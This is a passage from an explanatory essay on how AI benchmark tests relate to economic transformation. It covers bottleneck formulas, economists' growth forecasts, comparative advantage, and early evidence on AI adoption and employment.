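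Astra multiplied its money 31 times, a higher multiple than Suleyman's test requires, but it started with only $500, and a single vending machine can't make use of much more. If even a strong player can add only about $62,500 in a year, an agent that started with $100,000 would end with about $162,500 at best. Suleyman's test is harder because the agent has to find a business large enough to earn $900,000, and then find customers for it.

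AutoVend comes closer in time span and return multiple, but its market was easy enough that following a fixed set of rules multiplied the money more than fivefold. A tenfold return there would be much less impressive than one in a real market.

Luna had the amount of real money the test specifies and roughly the time it allows. To pass, it would have needed to average $180,000 a month in profit, 45 times its monthly sales.

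An online shop would more closely match Suleyman's 2023 instruction, which specified a retail web platform. Shi and colleagues list several simulations of online selling, including MerchantBench, which covers a single store, and E-Commerce Bench, in which one agent runs up to four. In September 2026, Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform for running real businesses that gives agents email, a phone, banking and a web browser. Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for outsiders. The company has been unusually open about its agents' failures, but it now has a product to promote.

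## What passing a test would mean for the economy

If Luna had turned its $100,000 into $1 million, the result would have been remarkable for one shop but too small to show up in national statistics. A pass matters to the economy because other companies can then buy the same ability for their own work. The size of the effect depends on the price, how quickly companies change, and above all the work that machines still can't do.

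### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted a term for AI that would matter enormously whether or not it resembled a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

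- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that causes such a change.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the technology that causes the change, for example in surveillance or weapons.

The second way is close to Nilsson's employment test, but it fills several of that test's gaps by setting a pass mark, limiting the cost, and fixing the jobs at a particular year. The other two ways don't require anything like the full range of human abilities. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but did not claim it had to.

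Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people took the term to mean something much smaller than he intended, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. He added that this transformation may have been more or less inevitable by 1810, when most of its effects were still to come. Similarly, an AI system could pass a decisive test long before it affected anyone's income.

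Other definitions use economic growth. Average income in the US has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, which doubles it every 35 years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, called growth in world output of more than 30% a year "explosive". At that rate output doubles in less than three years. These definitions are easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution, but they miss changes that don't show up in output, such as a government using AI to watch everyone.

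### From a pass to a changed economy

Passing a test shows that a machine has a capability, but for that capability to change the economy, the machine has to become cheaper than the people who do the work, and companies have to adopt it and usually reorganise what their other workers do.

Cost is the most encouraging of these for software. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) includes a summary of a study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis that found the price of "intelligence" from language models had fallen roughly a thousandfold. The computer scientist Boaz Barak estimates in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that the price of any given level of ability falls by a factor of ten or more each year. If that continues, a project that costs $150 in computing when a model first completes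 it will cost about $15 a year later. Robots are a harder case because somebody has to manufacture each one.

Companies don't adopt machines as soon as they are cheap. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects growth, leaves out one obstacle to adoption, rules that could stop machines from replacing lawyers or judges. Adoption can also come in jumps. According to EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, automating one task changes how worthwhile it is to automate another, so a company may buy a whole package of tools at once. For instance, software that writes invoices saves little while a clerk still has to type in the orders, but much more once the orders arrive electronically.

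Reorganising the work can take longest. In an article from MIT, Erik Brynjolfsson says that factories were using electricity in the 1890s, but productivity didn't surge until the 1920s because nobody knew how to rearrange the work around it. He hoped that businesses would need less than 30 years for AI.

An AI that can do one of a job's tasks may still leave others to people. Brynjolfsson counts 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, including reading medical images, counselling patients and coordinating their care with other doctors. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more.

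### Bottlenecks

Suppose a company inspects houses. Fifty of its employees visit houses and 50 write reports, and each inspection needs one visit and one report. Then software becomes able to write the reports for almost nothing. If the 50 writers sit idle, the company still inspects only as many houses as before. If they all learn to do visits, it inspects twice as many. After that, better report-writing software can't increase the number of inspections, because it is limited by the number of visits.

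The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let *f* be the share of labour time that the company automates, and let *s* be the speed-up, meaning how many times faster people get through that part of the work. A job that used to take one hour now takes (1 − *f*) hours for the old part and *f*/*s* hours for the automated part. Output per worker therefore rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

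Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and Windows on Theory takes an equivalent formula from the economist Benjamin Jones. The table shows the formula's results for different values. In the last column, the machines are so fast and cheap that *f*/*s* is practically zero.

| Share of labour time automated (*f*) | *s* = 2 | *s* = 10 | Negligible time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.09 times | 1.17 times | 1.19 times |
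| 50% | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 1.98 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Automating the first half of all work doubles output per worker at best, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. The speed-up on automated tasks, *s*, matters just as much. If checking and correcting the machine takes people half as long as doing the task used to, *s* is 2 and output can at most double, however many tasks are automated. Such checking is common. The anonymous blog Just a Tourist cites a survey of 3,200 employees in which correcting, rewriting and verifying AI output took up 37% of the time AI saved.

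The formula makes several assumptions, and most of them are generous to AI:

- **Freed workers move.** The report writers have to become good at visits. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* notes that an airline pilot can't retrain as a paediatrician in a day.
- **There is enough equipment and demand.** Twice as many visits need twice as many cars, and twice as many people who want to buy a house.
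- **The machines cost next to nothing**, at least in the last column.

Two other assumptions are pessimistic. The first is that customers need reports and visits in fixed proportions, but if reports become free, they might accept a much longer report in place of a visit. The second is that the remaining tasks never speed up, but AI might invent a drone that makes visits faster.

An automation rate from the Remote Labor Index can't be used as *f*, because it is a share of selected freelance projects, whereas *f* is a share of everybody's working time. Suppose that projects like these take up 10% of all working hours, and that AI can do 41% of them at no cost. Then *f* is about 4%, and output per worker rises by about 4%. Using the index's best scores as *f* would instead give a rise of 19% for July's 16% and 70% for November's 41%.

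### Why economists disagree

The bottleneck formula helps explain why serious economists' forecasts can differ by a factor of ten or more. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning MIT economist, made one of the lowest estimates. As *Just a Tourist* summarizes it, about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects 4.6% of all work. He estimated that this would raise productivity by 0.66% over the decade, which implies that AI cuts the cost of the affected tasks by only about 14%. Putting 4.6% into the formula with a speed-up of about 1.17 gives the same 0.66%.

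Acemoglu's estimate of which tasks AI can do is two years old and probably too low, given how much the models have improved. Yet if AI affected four times as many tasks and saved the same 14% on each, the gain would still be only 2.7%. A large gain would require greater savings per task as well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1. Goldman Sachs predicted about 1.5 points.

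Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, is more optimistic about the technology but expects its effects to arrive slowly. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth can speed up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", his term for tasks that hold back everything else. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on Taylor's blog Conversable Economist, repeats Jones's best historical argument. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't lift American growth above 2% for long either, though they may have kept it at that level.

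Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. Its most important number is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 producers need tasks in fixed proportions, as in the house inspections. At σ = 1 or more, no task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *c* of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

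(1 / (1 − *c*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ)

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Making it free and unlimited would add about 2% to GDP if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They calculate that automating half of all labour, which accounts for a third of GDP, would add only 18%, whereas the bottleneck formula gives a doubling. The main reason for the difference is that Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the other tasks fixed, so the people whose work is automated do not add to output elsewhere. Their 18% is therefore closer to the effect in the first few years, and output might double once people have found other work and companies have bought the equipment they need to do it.

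The result is very sensitive to σ. With the same third of GDP automated, output rises 18% at σ = 0.3, rises 50% at 0.5, and more than triples at 0.75. Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that automating remote work could raise output hugely, because remote work is easy to substitute for other work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that an average elasticity measured today can't rule out a bottleneck. For example, a company might replace most in-person meetings with video calls and still need an electrician on site.

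Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. They run it twice, once with machines that improve at the pace of the whole private economy since 1950, and once with machines that improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | As in the past | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
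| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but more than 75 years away | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the first simulation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at the old growth rate. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the real rate, so it already looks wrong in one respect. Another weakness is that Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. Halving ChatGPT's answers removes most of the estimated gap between machines and people.

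"Infinite income" is a mathematical result, not a prediction. As long as one essential task needs people, output depends on how many people there are and how good they are at that task. Jones and Tonetti suggest some candidates, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or teaching kindergarten. If 5% of tasks always need people, automating the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 in their model, and then growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%. But once machines can do everything, including building more machines, the model has no slow-growing input left to limit growth, and each year's output can be invested in more and better machines for the next. Going from 99% to 100% automation therefore has a much larger effect than any other step, and the explosive and cautious forecasts differ mainly on whether AI can ever reach 100%.

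Some critics think the explosion could begin sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model assumes new ideas improve all tasks alike, whereas inventors would have every reason to work on the bottlenecks. He also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers, whose number can grow quickly with investment, so that slowly improving human labour holds back growth less. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* argues that robot-run mines and factories could use their output to build more mines and factories, without waiting for hospitals to become more productive. During the industrial revolution, manufacturing grew enormously even though farms did not produce ten times more corn for each extra factory.

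A commenter on the same post replied that almost every product depends on steel, concrete, copper and many other goods within a few steps, so the self-sufficient part would have to be about as large as a big country's economy. The post's author accepts that the ordinary limit holds at first, but expects it to fail once AI can design and tune industrial machinery. Engineers could observe that change, which makes this a better argument to follow than one about elasticities.

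### Comparative advantage

Even a machine that is better than people at everything doesn't necessarily leave them without work. Hall made this point in the Foresight Institute post that connects the coffee test with Nilsson's, by applying David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to robots.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can proofread 100 pages or make four home visits to elderly people, and a person can proofread ten pages or make two visits. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 25 pages of proofreading for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only five. If the person makes the visits and trades each one for 15 pages of the robot's proofreading, both sides gain. The person gets 30 pages for an hour's work instead of ten, and the robot's owner gives up 15 pages per visit instead of 25.

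Hall notes an exception when a person is exactly one-tenth as good as the robot at everything, because then neither has anything to specialise in. He therefore proposed building robots that think differently enough from us to have different strengths. Language models already have different strengths from ours, since they can write a legal brief more easily than they can load a dishwasher.

A more serious limit is that the law guarantees a gain from trade, not a decent wage. Hall quotes the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that economists ignore a scenario many technologists find plausible, in which machines do almost all jobs for less than it costs a person to stay alive. In the example, the person's hour is valuable only because robot hours are scarce. If anyone can rent another robot for $2 an hour, a visit costs 50 cents, and a person who makes two visits an hour can't charge more than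 $1. Visits are still the person's best occupation, as Ricardo's law predicts, but the person can't live on them. Wages would stay up if robots, chips or electricity were scarce, if there were a legal requirement to use a person, or if customers preferred one.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the rise in the best Remote Labor Index score to 16.1% in July 2026 as a sign that AI systems were gaining economically useful abilities faster than people could find new things to be better at. In issue 464 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he asked what would happen to online work at 80%. The score has since passed 40%, so his claim about AI's progress looks strong. But the index can't measure how quickly people find new things to be better at, because its projects are fixed and won't include any new kinds of work that freelancers find.

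The same argument applies within a single job. According to Jones, automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its wages, as happened with radiologists, because the remaining 25% becomes the scarce part. Automating all the tasks lowers wages, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers. Whether the number of jobs goes up depends on demand. If AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, and patients want only 50% more scans, hospitals need a quarter fewer radiologists.

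### What has happened so far

The clearest evidence of bottlenecks comes from programming, where AI has advanced fastest. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan (2026) describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. The formula gives about the same 30% if writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast. The other 64% might be deciding what to build, testing and getting approval. Downloads did not rise to match, which suggests a further bottleneck in the time and interest of the people who use the software.

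McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows a similar pattern for large companies. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, the share that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. AI may still be useful to companies whose profits are flat, since competition may force them to pass their savings on to customers. The survey also relies on what managers believe, and people are poor judges of what AI does for them. In a trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed they were 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025 and much weaker than today's, so only the misjudgement is still relevant.

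Most US companies don't yet use AI. The share that reported using it to the Census Bureau rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that pace, half of all companies would be using it in a little under five years. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements and one that has rebuilt itself around agents both count equally as users.

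AI's effect on jobs is small overall but noticeable for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits the idea that AI does the simple tasks companies used to give to beginners. It could also be partly because companies hired too many young programmers in earlier years and then stopped. If the first explanation is right, companies may later have too few experienced workers for the tasks AI leaves to people, because fewer beginners will have been hired and trained.

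None of these figures shows that the economy is being transformed, but they don't rule it out, because the formula gives small gains until *f* is large and many of the surveyed companies began using agents only within the last year or two.

### What a pass on each test would imply

Of these tests, machines have so far passed only the Turing test, and the evidence above describes the economy a year and a half later. Sounding like a person is useful in jobs such as customer service, but it removes few bottlenecks elsewhere.

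A full pass of Nilsson's test would imply much more if the machines could do every job for less than people's wages. In that case, *f* could approach 100%, which is the condition for explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. If the machines cost more than that, a pass might change very little at first.

A partial pass is harder to interpret. Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test and Karnofsky's second criterion both set the threshold at half, measured by wages or jobs, and by the formula, reaching it would at most double output per worker. At its usual growth of 2% a year, the US economy doubles in 35 years without AI. A doubling in one decade would be extraordinary, but by itself it would fall well short of the industrial revolution, since American incomes have risen nearly twentyfold since 1870. The case for the halfway mark rests less on the jobs themselves than on Karnofsky's argument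 that AI with such broad abilities would probably be far better than people in some fields, perhaps including science.

Passing the coffee test would have almost no direct effect on the economy. GDP doesn't count coffee that people make for themselves at home, so a robot that made it would add only its own sale price. But if a robot with that skill could learn other chores too, it could do the physical work that software can't. If software had automated half of all labour time and doubled output per worker, and cheap robots then took over another 30%, output per worker would rise to five times its original level. The robots would add more than the software did while doing less of the work. Robots become more valuable as machines do more of the office work, so their slow progress in unfamiliar kitchens is worth following.

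A pass on Suleyman's test would affect a different step, because an agent that can find a product, have it made and sell it is doing the work that connects all the other tasks. Existing companies could take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity, but a company made up of agents from the start has nothing to reorganise. Clark expects organisations with few people or none to take over parts of the economy in this way. One lucky shop would not be evidence for this, but many reliable ones would suggest that adoption could go faster than in the past, and that surveys of existing companies miss much of the change. So far, agents running real shops have needed a lot of human help and have mostly lost money.

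### Transformation without a pass

AI could also transform the economy without coming close to human level on any of these tests. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as a whole. Such a system might be unable to make coffee, sell a lunch box or work as a receptionist.

Research is a small part of the economy, so automating it would add little to output directly. But other people can use a discovery again and again. If better research raised income growth from 2% to 3% a year, incomes after 30 years would be 34% higher than otherwise, even if machines replaced no one outside the laboratories. Discoveries can also speed up the leftover tasks, which the bottleneck formula treats as fixed. Some of the benefit would hardly appear in GDP. Taylor suggests that progress against cancer, heart disease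 and Alzheimer's could matter more to people than any extra growth.

The most dramatic version is AI that does research on AI, since each improvement would help to make the next. Clark describes a small part of this, in which Anthropic's Fable wrote a kernel (a program that runs directly on a graphics processor) that ran 18.7 times as fast as a standard optimised version. The best of the other attempts he lists was 14.4 times as fast. Programs like this make AI cheaper to train and run. But AI systems are best at well-defined tasks with a score at the end, such as writing kernels, and deciding which research is worth doing is not that kind of task.

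Research has bottlenecks of its own. If 20% of the time in a research project goes on things that AI can't do, such as waiting for cells to grow or recruiting patients for a trial, then AI can make the project at most five times faster, however well it does the rest. Good ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the growth models, contrasts those of Jones and his colleagues with a 2026 model by Davidson and others, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated quickly enough. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about whether AI can remove them faster than they start to limit growth.

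Karnofsky's third way, through surveillance or weapons, would not need economic growth. Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Machines have to master nearly every task in an economy to make it much richer, but they may need to master only one to do serious damage. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering and mediocre at everything else could help a criminal break into the financial system, yet it would score badly on Nilsson's list of jobs and fail a test set in a kitchen.
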